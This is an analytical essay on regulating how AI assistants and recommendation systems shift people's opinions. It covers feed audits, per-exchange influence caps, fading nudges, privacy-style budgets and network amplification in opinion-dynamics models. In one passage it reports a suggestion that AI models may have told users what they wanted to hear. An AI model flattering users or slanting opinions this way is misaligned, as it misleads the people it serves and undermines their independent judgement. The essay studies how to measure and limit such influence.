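A social network can influence its users by choosing which posts they see. Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed an audit of this selection that compares the feeds a platform would show to two hypothetical users who differ in one respect. For example, the audit could check that left-leaning and right-leaning users get similar medical advice about COVID-19. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, instead compare the platform's feed with what the user would see without the platform's selection, such as the latest posts from the accounts they follow, or a random sample of those posts.

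The standard that the platform has to meet is "decision robustness". Imagine two identical people, one of whom sees the platform's feed and the other the reference feed. Both then face the same choices, from where to have dinner to whom to vote for. The platform's algorithm is decision-robust if nobody could tell with confidence, from their choices, which person saw which feed. The auditor does not need to observe any real choices, and proceeds as follows:

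1. Invent a user, with a made-up history and list of followed accounts.
2. Run the platform's algorithm and the reference algorithm for this user, to obtain two feeds of m items each. The auditor doesn't need to know how the platform's algorithm works.
3. Shuffle the two feeds, so that their labels play no part in the test.
4. Treat the items in each feed as independent draws from a statistical model with r parameters, and estimate the parameters of each feed, θ₁ and θ₂.
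5. Fail the platform if (θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ I (θ₁ − θ₂) is greater than (2/m) χ²_r(1 − α).
6. Repeat this for other invented users, and pass the platform only if it never fails.

In step 5, I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the auditor can estimate a feed's parameters from that feed. The auditor calculates I for each of the two feeds and runs the test with each value. α is the probability that a platform fails by chance when both feeds come from the same source, and χ²_r(1 − α) is the corresponding cut-off from a standard statistical table.

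Suppose each post is either favourable or unfavourable to nuclear power, so the only parameter is the share of favourable posts. The reference feed has 100 posts, 50 of them favourable, and α is 5%. The cut-off is then 2 × 3.84 / 100, or 0.077. A platform feed with 63 favourable posts passes, and one with 64 fails.

The guarantee covers any user and any decision, even though the audit involves no users. A feed can affect someone's choices only through its content, so their decisions cannot contain more evidence about where the feed came from than the feed itself does. If a sufficiently powerful test can't tell two feeds apart, nobody can do so by looking at users' decisions. Cen and Shah describe the worst case as the "most gullible user", who draws every conclusion that the feed supports and brings no other beliefs to it. Real users are more stubborn or less attentive, so their decisions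 reveal less about the feed.

The proof applies only as feeds become very long, and it requires the items to be independent draws from a certain family of distributions. With several parameters, the test is only approximately the most powerful. Cen and Shah also show that a platform can pass more easily by making its feeds more varied, because varied posts reveal less about their average. They welcome this as an incentive for diversity, but it also lets the average lean of two users' feeds differ more.

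The main difficulty for a population bound is that feeds can be indistinguishable one at a time and still differ in total. In the example, a platform may turn an even feed into one with 63% favourable posts. If the auditor tests 100 invented users instead of one and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%, each user's test must be more lenient, allowing up to 72% favourable posts in each feed. Pooling the same 10,000 posts into a single test would allow only about 51.4%. Testing users separately therefore gives the platform the most leeway when it tilts every feed in the same direction, which is what moves the mean opinion. The distance also has no sign, so an auditor who added up distances could not tell whether the tilts cancel out.

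For an AI assistant, someone also has to choose the reference. An edited post can be compared with the original, and a social media feed with a chronological one, but a question about nuclear power has no such default answer. Whoever writes the reference answer therefore decides which answers count as neutral. The choice of reference matters on social media too. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a user who follows conspiracy theorists has a reference feed full of conspiracy theories, and the audit would not stop the platform from showing them.

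### Audits over time

Cen and Shah's audit covers one feed at one moment. Suppose a platform shows a user 60 favourable posts out of 100 every day for 30 days, while the reference feed always has 50. The platform passes the audit each day. But over the month it has shown 1,800 favourable posts out of 3,000, when a test that pools all 30 days would allow only about 1,575. A platform that knows when the audit will happen can also comply only on that day.

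*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (Huleihel and Refael, 2024) extends the audit to a period of time. It drops the assumption that successive feeds are independent and models each stream of content as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next item depend on the current one. The platform gives the auditor anonymous data on what users saw and on the corresponding reference feeds. The auditor then estimates how much the transition probabilities differ between the actual and reference feeds, and adds up the differences over users and periods. The paper calls this measure "belief-variability", although it is computed entirely from the content, without asking users what they believe.

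Their test has two thresholds. With a chosen level of confidence, it distinguishes a total difference below the lower threshold from one above the higher threshold, but it guarantees nothing for totals in between. This is closer to an influence budget than Cen and Shah's test, which checks for any difference, because it allows the platform a certain amount. The auditor needs enough data for every type of content to appear many times, so auditing a rarely discussed topic could take a long time.

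Huleihel and Refael also average over users instead of protecting the most gullible one. They argue that a worst-case standard would raise too many false alarms, that fake accounts could fool it, and that it would leave ordinary users no room to change their minds gradually. These are reasonable objections for a regulator concerned with the mean. But an average would hide the influence of a platform that altered the feeds of only a small number of undecided voters.

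### Should accurate information count?

Someone who changes their mind after learning something true about reactor safety has been influenced, but it seems odd to count this against an assistant. One option is to count only false claims against the budget. Persuasion trials give some support for focusing on accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. In the 2026 trials, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with opinion change, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

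But a budget for false claims would not cover the assistant in the nuclear example. Its answers were accurate, but their favourable tone still moved 100,000 people across the midpoint. An assistant can also mislead by mentioning only the true facts that support one side. To limit this kind of influence, a regulator needs some idea of how a fair presentation would have changed people's opinions.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polls as that standard. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about which way opinion should move may still agree that this is a fair way to move it, because participants learn about the issue and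 change their minds mainly for reasons they themselves accept.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They asked 4,088 people to discuss them with one of six AI models. Unlike the models in the persuasion trials, these had no instructions to persuade anyone. A control group talked to the same models about travel.

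People who discussed the proposals still changed their answers by an average of about 9 points out of 100 on the political questions and 13 on those about AI, though some of this is ordinary inconsistency between two answers to the same question. The average shift on each proposal tended to go in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, but the control group showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects.

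The AI conversations and the deliberative polls differed in their effect on polarization. The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans about 3 points closer together, but the conversations left the gap unchanged. The spread of individual opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly after the AI conversations, although the rise was not clearly different from that in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

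A regulator could use such polls to count only the difference between the two shifts against a provider's influence budget. If deliberation raises support for a proposal by 4 points and an assistant raises it by 5, one point counts against the budget. If the assistant instead lowers support by 4 points, eight points count. This method would catch an assistant that used true facts selectively without penalizing assistants for informing people.

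However, it would work only for large effects. The biggest of the four polls had 962 participants. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average shift in that poll has a standard error of about 0.6 points, 60 times the cap on one exchange in the nuclear example. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed within a few years. They add that an assistant might sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll would, and they advise against using the benchmark as a training target.

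Any exemption a regulator chooses has to apply to the population bound as well as to the caps. Suppose fair and accurate answers do not count towards the caps, and they make ten million users 2 points more favourable to nuclear power. Every exchange complies, but the population has moved four times as far as a bound of half a point allows. To avoid this, the regulator would have to define the baseline as the opinions people would have held with a fair source of information, rather than without the AI system. That baseline is harder to estimate, because it can't be measured from a group that simply goes without the assistant.

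## How small influences add up in one person over time

According to premise 3, caps on individual exchanges limit the total effect on one user. In the nuclear example, 25 exchanges a year, each moving a user's opinion by at most 0.01 points out of 100, can move it by at most 0.25 points. But someone who talks to an assistant every day would pass 25 exchanges within a month. The effect of an exchange also fades as people forget an argument or drift back to their earlier views. Whether daily use can keep pushing an opinion further depends on how fast the effects fade.

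### Nudges that fade

Suppose an assistant nudges a user by ε points every day in the same direction, and a share r of the accumulated shift survives from each day to the next. This share is the retention. The user has moved by ε after the first day's nudge, by ε + rε after the second, and after t days by

ε(1 + r + r² + … + r^(t−1)) = ε(1 − r^t) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, r^t shrinks towards zero and the total settles at

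ε / (1 − r)

At this level, the user forgets exactly as much each day as the assistant adds.

If a user has ten exchanges a day and each shifts their opinion by 0.1 points, the daily influence is 1 point. If 90% of the accumulated shift survives each day, the total settles at 10 points and is close to 9 after three weeks. If 99% survives, the formula gives 100 points, which is the whole scale. The linear model no longer holds there, since a user who starts at 60 has only 40 points left to move and someone nearly convinced probably responds less to further arguments.

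In a variant of the model, each day's exchanges close 1% of the gap between the user's opinion and the top of the scale. A user with a baseline of 0 still moves 1 point on the first day, but with 99% retention the shift settles at about 50 points instead of 100. With 90% retention, it settles at about 9 points instead of 10. The simple formula is therefore accurate for small totals but overstates large ones, so it errs on the safe side.

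A regulator can turn the formula round to obtain a cap. If L is the largest total shift allowed and a user has k exchanges a day, the cap on each exchange is

c = L(1 − r) / k

With a lifetime limit of 2 points, ten exchanges a day and 90% retention, each exchange may move the user by at most 0.02 points. The table shows how strongly this per-exchange limit depends on retention.

| Retention per day | Share of a nudge left after 30 days | Settled total from 1 point a day | Cap per exchange for a 2-point limit |
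|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost none | 2 points | 0.1 points |
| 90% | 4% | 10 points | 0.02 points |
| 97% | 40% | 33 points | 0.006 points |
| 99% | 74% | 100 points | 0.002 points |
| 100% | all | no limit | 0 |

In the bottom row, influence doesn't fade, so the total can eventually exceed the limit under any per-exchange cap above zero, unless the number of exchanges is also restricted.

### What follow-up surveys found

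In their 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again one month after they had talked to GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. If nudges fade at a constant rate, both figures mean that about 97% of the effect remains from one day to the next. The 90% daily retention in the example was therefore too low, and the cap should be 0.006 points instead of 0.02.

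Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the 2026 trials over a longer period. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. In this group, talking to an AI had originally moved opinion by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 points, or about 14%, remained. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither those who had talked to an AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser donated detectably more to charity than the control group.

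The estimate that 14% of the effect remained is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points (3% to 26% of the original effect), and the researchers didn't preregister the follow-up. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a constant rate of forgetting. If people kept 97% of a nudge each day, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different AI models and different issues, but it suggests that most of an effect fades quickly while a small part lasts much longer.

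The part of a nudge that lasts could matter more than the part that fades. Suppose 90% of each nudge fades at the rate in the example and the other 10% is permanent. With a nudge of 1 point a day, the fading part settles at 9 points, but the permanent part grows by 0.1 points every day, so after a year the total is about 45 points and still rising. A regulator who surveyed people one month after a nudge would find 14% of it left. If the regulator assumed constant fading, they would conclude that the total settles at about 16 points.

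A more cautious estimate doesn't need a particular forgetting curve. The total after many days is the daily nudge multiplied by the sum of the shares of a nudge that survive after 0 days, 1 day, 2 days and so on. If 36% survives after one month and 14% after ten, and the share never rises in between, the sum over the ten months is between about 50 and 130, so a daily nudge of 1 point would add up to about 50 to 130 points in the linear model. To keep the total below 2 points over that period, with ten exchanges a day, the cap per exchange would have to be between about 0.0015 and 0.004 points. That is at least five times as strict as the 0.02 points that 90% retention allows.

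### Months of repeated use

These calculations assume that each nudge in a long series works like a single conversation. Neither project tested this assumption, since participants normally discussed an issue only once. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations "sustain or compound" the effects.

In *Talk2AI*, the closest study to real repeated use, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) assigned Italian adults to one of four language models and one of three topics (climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation). Each person discussed their topic with the same model in a ten-turn conversation once a week for four weeks. Afterwards, participants rated, on a scale up to 100, how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original view.

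The data will help researchers see whether people's reactions change over several weeks, but researchers can't use them to estimate the retention r. Participants reported how much they had changed but not in which direction, and people are not always good judges of what has influenced them. Every participant talked to an AI, so researchers can't tell how opinions would have changed without one. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 770 are in the final dataset, and those who stayed for four long conversations may differ from those who left. Four conversations in a month is also far fewer than ten exchanges a day.

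A better experiment would randomly assign people to one, four or no conversations with the same slant and survey everyone at the same time after the last one. If 36% of the effect remains after each month, four weekly conversations should have about 2.9 times the effect of a single one. A smaller ratio would suggest that people tire of the argument or that it has little left to add, while a larger one would suggest that the conversations reinforce each other. In that case, a provider that tests its exchanges only on new users would underestimate their combined effect. If each exchange made the next one 10% more effective, 25 exchanges would together have almost four times the effect predicted by multiplying the first one's effect by 25.

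Effects may also appear late. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) studied people who argued about politics with help from an AI. Those who argued against their own side seemed to get better at seeing the other side's perspective some time afterwards, and the change seemed to last longer. The evidence is weak because the sample was small and 34% of participants dropped out between sessions. It also concerns attitudes towards opponents more than opinions on policy. But if some effects grow after an exchange ends, even a correct measurement taken immediately afterwards would underestimate them.

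### Budgets for privacy

The best-developed theory of how small amounts use up a budget comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. For example, a hospital might add a random number to its count of diabetic patients before publishing it, so that nobody can tell from the count whether a particular patient is diabetic.

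The definition compares two databases that differ only in one person's record. An analysis has a privacy loss of at most η (usually written ε in textbooks) if switching from either database to the other makes no possible result more than e^η times as probable. If η is 0.01, one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most about 1%.

Losses from several analyses add up, a rule known as basic composition. After two analyses, the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e^η × e^η = e^(2η), and after k analyses the total loss is at most kη. This corresponds to the multiplication in the nuclear example. The bound becomes useless when k is large. For example, 10,000 analyses with a loss of 0.01 each have a combined limit of 100, which allows results to be e^100 times as probable with one database as with the other.

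Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a better limit in 2010, now called advanced composition. Apart from a small probability δ, the total loss is at most

η√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kη(e^η − 1)

If δ is one in a million, the limit for the same 10,000 analyses is about 6.3 instead of 100. For small η, the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of analyses until that number becomes very large.

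The saving arises because the losses partly cancel. The random noise makes some results look more like the database with the patient's record and others more like the one without it. The losses therefore have different signs, and their sum behaves like the position of someone who steps forwards and backwards at random. The last term in the formula covers the average drift, which does grow in proportion to k. This drift is tiny because the definition prevents any result from being much more probable with one database than with the other, so the results can't consistently point to the same database. With η at 0.01, the average loss per analysis is at most about 0.0001.

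A cap on the influence of each exchange doesn't limit how far a user's opinion drifts over many exchanges. An assistant that moves a user 0.01 points towards nuclear power every time complies with a cap of 0.01 points. If the effects don't fade, 10,000 such exchanges add up to 100 points. If the direction were random, the total would typically be about 1 point. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured directional biases consistent enough that a regulator can't assume the nudges will cancel.

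Even a slight lean towards one side eventually outweighs random variation. Suppose an assistant's nudges vary randomly by about 0.1 points and favour one side by 0.01 points on average. After 100 exchanges, the lean and the random variation each contribute about 1 point. After 2,500, the lean contributes 25 points and the random variation about 5. A regulator can therefore use the looser per-exchange limit that square-root growth allows only if it also caps the average lean, and the cap on the lean has to be much smaller than the per-exchange limit.

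### Keeping an account

Another idea from differential privacy transfers more easily. Analysts often choose their next question after seeing earlier answers, so nobody knows in advance how many analyses there will be or how much privacy each will use up. In 2016 Ryan Rogers, Aaron Roth, Jonathan Ullman and Vadhan described a "privacy filter" for this situation. It tracks the total privacy loss, checks before each analysis whether the new loss would fit within the budget, and halts if it wouldn't.

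An influence account would record the estimated shift in one user's opinion on one topic. Each day the provider would multiply the balance by the retention rate and then add the new nudges. With a limit of 2 points, 90% retention and exchanges worth 0.1 points each, ten exchanges on the first day bring the balance to 1 point. It falls to 0.9 overnight, and ten more exchanges on the second day bring it to 1.9. The next night it falls to 1.71, which leaves room for only two exchanges on the third day. From then on the user can have about two a day, or ten a day if each is worth 0.02 points. The account enforces the same limit as the cap calculated earlier, but it also works for people who use the assistant irregularly.

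Influence differs from privacy loss in several other ways. A hospital chooses how much noise it adds and can prove the privacy loss, whereas a provider has to estimate its influence. At ten exchanges a day, an undetected error of 0.005 points per exchange would add up to 18 points over a year if none of the effect faded. Privacy limits also apply to every possible person in the database, whereas trials measure only an average effect across users.

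The effect of a nudge can grow after the exchange, whereas once a hospital has published a count with noise, nothing people do with the count alone can increase the privacy loss from it. A user who has become slightly more favourable to nuclear power may start to read pro-nuclear newsletters and shift further in that direction because of them. The later shift is also an effect of the exchange, since it would not have happened otherwise, but it would never appear in the account.

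Unlike published information, influence can be undone. A provider that records the direction of each nudge could offset 2 points in favour of nuclear power with 2 points against. But the limit still has to hold at every moment, because a user may vote in November and return to their baseline opinion only in December.

### Moving people in small steps

The retention formula treats every nudge alike, however far the assistant's position is from the user's. In bounded-confidence models, people are influenced only by views fairly close to their own. Chen and Zaman (2025), in *Optimizing Influence Campaigns*, worked out how best to persuade such a population.

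In their model, an "agent" is an account that posts on a social network to shift its followers' opinions. Under their main settings, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, a follower moves 0.3% of the way towards a post within 10 points of their own opinion and doesn't move if the post is further away. For a follower at 40, a post at 50 has the largest upward effect, raising their opinion by 0.03 points, while a post at 51 or 100 has no effect. Once the follower has reached 41, the best position for a post is 51. The most effective campaign therefore keeps its posts at the edge of what its audience will accept and adjusts them as the audience's opinions shift.

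Without the 10-point cut-off, the follower would average opinions as in DeGroot's model. A post at 100 would move someone at 40 by 0.18 points, six times as far as a post at 50, so the best campaign would always argue for the most extreme position. A cap of 0.03 points per post would slow this campaign, but it would make no difference in the bounded-confidence model, where no post can move anyone further than that.

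Chen and Zaman tested both kinds of campaign on two samples of 30,000 Twitter users, one from the 2016 US presidential election and one from the French *gilets jaunes* protests. A single agent posted ten times a day to at most 100 followers, or 0.3% of the network. Its position could change by at most 0.1 points a day, so that it wouldn't look unnatural. In the election network, the campaign whose position moved with its audience's raised the 95th percentile (the opinion that 95% of users fall below) from 85 to 95 in a year. A campaign that always argued for 100 had almost no effect because its followers ignored it. Ten agents with ten followers each had more effect than a single agent with 100 followers, since each could stay close to a different part of the opinion range.

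The agent's daily limit shows how little a step cap may achieve. If a follower trails the agent by about 3 points and nobody else influences them, each post moves them 0.01 points, and ten posts a day are enough for them to keep pace with the agent. The follower moves 36 points in a year, even though every post complies with the cap in the nuclear example.

These results come from simulations, and the researchers chose the 10-point cut-off and the strength of each post instead of measuring them. Their model has no forgetting, so only the views of other users can pull someone back. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a person's innate opinion would also pull them back, so stubbornness plays much the same role as forgetting. The algorithm was also given everyone's exact opinion, and steps of 0.1 points are much finer than the distinctions in the text they generated. When asked for a tweet with an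 opinion of 10 out of 100 on supporting Hillary Clinton, GPT-4o-mini wrote one calling her the perfect choice for president. It got the direction right when the scale ran from −100 to 100.

People also seem more open in conversation with an AI than the model assumes. In the 2026 trials, 48% of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after an AI argued for it, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. Some who switched may already have been close to the midpoint, but a strict 10-point cut-off would make such large changes in a single conversation very unlikely. A cap on exchanges would therefore prevent some real persuasion that happens all at once.

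A cap on each exchange would not prevent slow opinion change, whether or not people ignore views far from their own. Many small nudges can move a person as far as a few large ones if they point the same way and fade slowly. Premise 3 therefore holds only if there is also a limit on the running total. Until someone measures how much of the effect lasts over months of regular use, it is safest to calculate that total as if nothing fades within the year. Under the yearly limit of 0.25 points from the nuclear example, an assistant that followed the agent's strategy would have to stop on the third day, after 25 exchanges.

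## How influences spread and add up through a social network

Premise 4 is that capping the influence on each user also bounds the effect on the whole population, because the gain is finite and known. Even among people who never speak to one another, the direction of the nudges matters. Independent one-point nudges in random directions nearly cancel, as in the earlier example, and typically shift the mean of a million users by only 0.001 points. But if 51% of the nudges go up and 49% go down, the mean rises by 0.02 points, and if they all go up, it rises by a full point.

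Nudges from one AI system are unlikely to be independent, because the same model answers everyone and any slant it picked up in training can affect all its answers on a topic. Competition between systems may not make the nudges much more independent. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that language models from different families had largely similar biases across topics, possibly because developers train them on overlapping internet data. Premise 4 therefore has to hold when nudges push opinion in the same direction and people pass them on.

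### Three limits in the Friedkin-Johnsen model

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the final opinions equal Vs, where s is the list of innate opinions and V is the matrix (I − (I − Λ)W)⁻¹Λ. *Intransigence or compromise* cites a lemma showing that if the network connects everyone and everyone has some stubbornness, V has no negative entries and each of its rows adds up to 1. Each final opinion is therefore a weighted average of innate opinions.

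Suppose an AI system shifts each person's innate opinion once, by an amount δ_j that is at most ε in either direction. Person i's final opinion then changes by

|Σ_j V_ij δ_j| ≤ Σ_j V_ij ε = ε

Nobody's final opinion moves by more than ε, however many friends they have, because averaging spreads a one-off shift around but cannot enlarge it. In the earlier example of Ann and Ben, who each have stubbornness 0.5, raising Ben's innate opinion by 0.03 raises his final opinion by 0.02 and Ann's by 0.01. If the system raises both innate opinions by 0.03, both final opinions rise by exactly 0.03.

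A nudge that the system repeats at every update behaves differently. Let D(t) be the largest distance between anyone's opinion and their baseline after t updates, and let λ be the smallest stubbornness in the population. At the next update, a person gives a weight of at most 1 − λ to opinions that are at most D(t) off, and then receives a new nudge of at most ε. Hence

D(t+1) ≤ (1 − λ)D(t) + ε

This is the same sum as for nudges that fade in one person, with 1 − λ replacing the retention r, so the total never exceeds ε/λ. If everyone has the same stubbornness and receives the same nudge, the total reaches this limit. With λ = 0.1, a nudge of 0.1 points at every update eventually moves everyone by a full point.

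Without stubbornness, nothing pulls people back, so their opinions can drift all the way to the end of the scale. In the DeGroot example with three people, person 2 has a social power of 3/7. If a system nudges only person 2, by 0.007 at every update, all three opinions end up rising by 0.003 per update, or 0.3 after 100 updates.

Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) state in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* that opinions settle, rather than drift without limit, if and only if everyone is stubborn or is influenced, directly or through others, by someone who is. Most real populations presumably meet this condition, but the network can still greatly amplify a small nudge. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, one never changes their mind, while the other 99 have no stubbornness and listen equally to the whole group. If a system nudges those 99 by ε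 at every update, they settle 100ε away from their baseline. A regulator therefore needs to know roughly how stubborn people are to judge how large the total shift could be.

### A hub and four followers

The effect on the mean also depends on whom a system influences. Consider five people in a star. The person in the middle, the hub, listens equally to four followers, and each follower listens only to the hub. Everyone has stubbornness 0.2.

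Suppose the system raises the hub's innate opinion by one unit. Let h be the resulting rise in the hub's final opinion and f the rise in each follower's. The hub gives a weight of 0.2 to the innate opinion and 0.8 to the followers, and the followers give 0.8 to the hub, so

h = 0.2 + 0.8f and f = 0.8h

The solution is h = 0.556 and f = 0.444. The same method gives the effect of raising one follower's innate opinion instead.

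| Whose innate opinion rises by 1 | Hub | That follower | Each other follower | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hub's | 0.556 | – | 0.444 | 0.467 |
| One follower's | 0.111 | 0.289 | 0.089 | 0.133 |

If nobody influenced anybody, a unit shift in one person would move the mean of five people by 0.2. In the star, the same shift moves the mean by 0.467 if the person is the hub and by 0.133 if the person is a follower. The five effects still add up to 1, so a cap on every person bounds the mean just as well as it would without a network. A cap on the average nudge bounds it less tightly, because a system that shifts the hub by five points and leaves the other four people alone has an average nudge of one point but moves the mean by 2.3 points. This is one argument for unequal caps.

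The hub's effect barely shrinks as the star grows. With a million followers, shifting the hub's innate opinion by one point still moves the mean by 0.444 points. If a system shifts everyone's innate opinion by one point, up or down at random, the followers' shifts nearly cancel but the hub's does not, so the mean moves by about 0.44 points instead of the 0.001 expected if everyone had equal influence. Random nudges therefore cancel only if they are independent and nobody has much influence.

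Boudourides (2026), in *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*, argues that measures of influence should account for how susceptible people are as well as their position in the network. In the five-person star, if the hub's stubbornness is 0.05, a one-unit shift in its innate opinion moves the mean by only 0.175, less than an average person would move it without a network. If the hub's stubbornness is 0.8, the same shift moves the mean by 0.8.

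Hubs in real networks may tend to be stubborn. Achitouv, Chavalarias and Lahoche (2026), in *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model*, followed 165,400 accounts through the climate debate on Twitter in 2022. From one week to the next, more than 3% of isolated accounts switched between the pro-climate and denialist sides, compared with under 0.5% of moderately connected accounts and almost none of the best connected. Achitouv and colleagues point out that this does not show that popularity makes people stubborn, because stubborn people may also attract followers.

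A system that edits posts can shift the opinions of a stubborn hub's followers without persuading the hub. If it slants a completely stubborn hub's posts by one unit, the hub's opinion doesn't change, but each follower's opinion rises by 0.8.

### An AI system between users

Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this kind of editing across a whole network. Each person's opinion x passes through the AI system before others perceive it, and comes out as

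f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

Here m is the share of the original opinion that survives the edit, and ν is the "neutral point", the one opinion the system leaves unchanged. With m = 0.95 and ν = 0.8, the edit moves a post at 0.4 to 0.42 and a post at 0.9 to 0.895. The average one-off bias is the average change that a single edit would make to people's innate opinions. With the same m and ν and a mean innate opinion of 0.4, it is 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.02.

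The final shift in the mean is easy to work out if everyone has the same stubbornness λ and the network is balanced, meaning that the weights other people give to each person add up to 1. Friendships in which both sides influence each other equally are an example. In a balanced network without the AI system, the mean stays at the mean innate opinion. Let b be the one-off bias and d the final shift in the mean. Because a share m of the shift survives each edit,

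d = (1 − λ)(m·d + b)

and therefore

d = b × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The fraction on the right is the gain. With λ = 0.1 and m = 0.95, it is 0.9/0.145, or about 6.2. The one-off bias of 0.02 therefore shifts the mean by 0.124, from 0.4 (against) to 0.524 (slightly in favour). About 90% of the shift occurs within 15 updates. The gain exceeds 1 whenever m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With light editing, this holds for any stubbornness below about a half.

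The weakest edits have the highest gain. With m = 0.99, the one-off bias in this example falls to 0.004 but the gain rises to 8.3. With m = 0.8, the bias is 0.08 but the gain is only 3.2, because people soon get close to the neutral point and the edits have less left to change. The total shift still grows with the strength of the editing, from 0.033 at m = 0.99 to 0.124 at m = 0.95 and 0.257 at m = 0.8. A regulator who measured the gain of a heavily slanted system and applied it to a subtle one would underestimate the subtle system's gain and set the cap too high.

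Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI system to an "invisible neighbor" who always holds the opinion ν. With m = 0.95, people act as if they gave this neighbour 5% of the attention they have for others. Sprenger and colleagues similarly model a recommendation system as an extra user whom everyone listens to and who holds the opinion of the recommended item. They calculate the lowest and highest final opinions the system can produce by having it recommend only items at one end of the scale, then only items at the other. If everyone has a stubbornness of 0.1 and gives the system 5% of their attention, these two extremes are 31 points apart on a 100-point scale. The system can also change the opinions of people who never see its recommendations, because they are influenced by people who do.

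Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links, because real networks are not balanced and real editing is not linear. They based the simulated edits on their measurements of Gemma 3, which gave a curve for each topic showing how the model changes posts at every point of the scale. Each simulated user had an innate opinion near 0.25 or 0.75, and stubbornness varied between users around a chosen average. In most of the experiments, 60% of users let the model edit everything they posted. The average opinion had settled after 100 updates, even when individual opinions were still changing.

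A population that leaned against abortion became more favourable to it as more users adopted the editing tool. Across topics, more biased edits tended to go with larger shifts in the long-run average opinion. The shift was largest when users were not very stubborn and the population was almost evenly divided, with the AI system favouring the slightly smaller side. The largest gain was 8.9. Results were similar on Facebook and Google Plus networks.

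The figure of 8.9 is a ratio to the one-off bias, which the researchers calculated from innate opinions. Once users have influenced each other, many hold more moderate opinions, and the model may slant moderate posts more than the original ones. Some of the ratio may therefore come from a larger slant rather than from the slant spreading through the network. The ratio is also the largest among the settings the researchers tried, and they chose the stubbornness values instead of measuring them. They suggest a large study with real users as the next step.

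### From the gain to a cap

The regulator divides the population bound by the gain to get a cap on the slant of each post. With the half-point bound from the nuclear example and a gain of 6.2, the cap is 0.5/6.2, or about 0.08 points. However, the provider of a subtle system could have an m close to 1, and the gain then approaches (1 − λ)/λ, so the safe choice is to divide by that limit instead.

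| Stubbornness λ | Gain with m = 0.95 | Largest gain, (1 − λ)/λ | Safe cap on slant for a half-point bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.7 | 19 | 0.026 points |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 9 | 0.056 points |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 4 | 0.125 points |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.21 points |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 points |

These caps hold in any network if they apply to every post and λ is the smallest stubbornness in the network. If they limit only the average slant, they hold only in balanced networks. In the five-person star, where λ is 0.2, a provider could slant the hub's posts by five units and leave the followers' posts unchanged. The average slant would be one unit, but the mean opinion would shift by 10.7 units instead of the four in the table.

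The gain in the table compares the final shift with the slant of a single post, although people read slanted posts at every update. A yearly budget that adds up every nudge as if none faded already includes this repetition. In a balanced network, passing an opinion on redistributes a shift without adding to the total, and stubbornness can only reduce the total. If nobody's nudges add up to more than u over the year, the mean therefore cannot move by more than u in that year, even if λ is zero, so the gain for this kind of budget is at most 1. The yearly limit in the nuclear example, which assumed a gain of 2, could then rise from 0.25 points to 0.5, leaving aside whatever remains from earlier years.

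In an unbalanced network, timing can push the gain above 1, though a provider could hardly do this by accident. Suppose a system uses the hub's whole yearly budget u in the five-person star, and one update later uses the followers' budgets. Each follower receives 0.8u through the hub and u directly, so the mean moves by 1.44u. The excess is modest here, but it could be larger for people at the end of a long chain in which each person listens mainly to the one before.

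The limit's effect also depends on whose budget an exchange counts against. When a writing assistant edits one post for a user with a million followers, that single exchange nudges a million readers. If the provider counts it only against the author's budget, the caps no longer limit the influence readers receive. The argument for a gain of 1 requires counting it against every reader's budget, but a company that sells a writing assistant may not know who the readers are.

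### Forceful agents

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009), in *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, studied populations in which a few agents influence others but rarely listen. In their model, agents meet in pairs and normally both adopt the average of their two opinions. A "forceful" agent, such as a media outlet or a political leader, can instead pull the other agent towards its own opinion while keeping that opinion unchanged. Even forceful agents listen occasionally, so everyone eventually agrees. The opinion they agree on depends on who happens to meet whom, but its expected value is a weighted average of the starting opinions. An agent's excess influence is its weight in that average minus 1/n, the equal share in a population of n.

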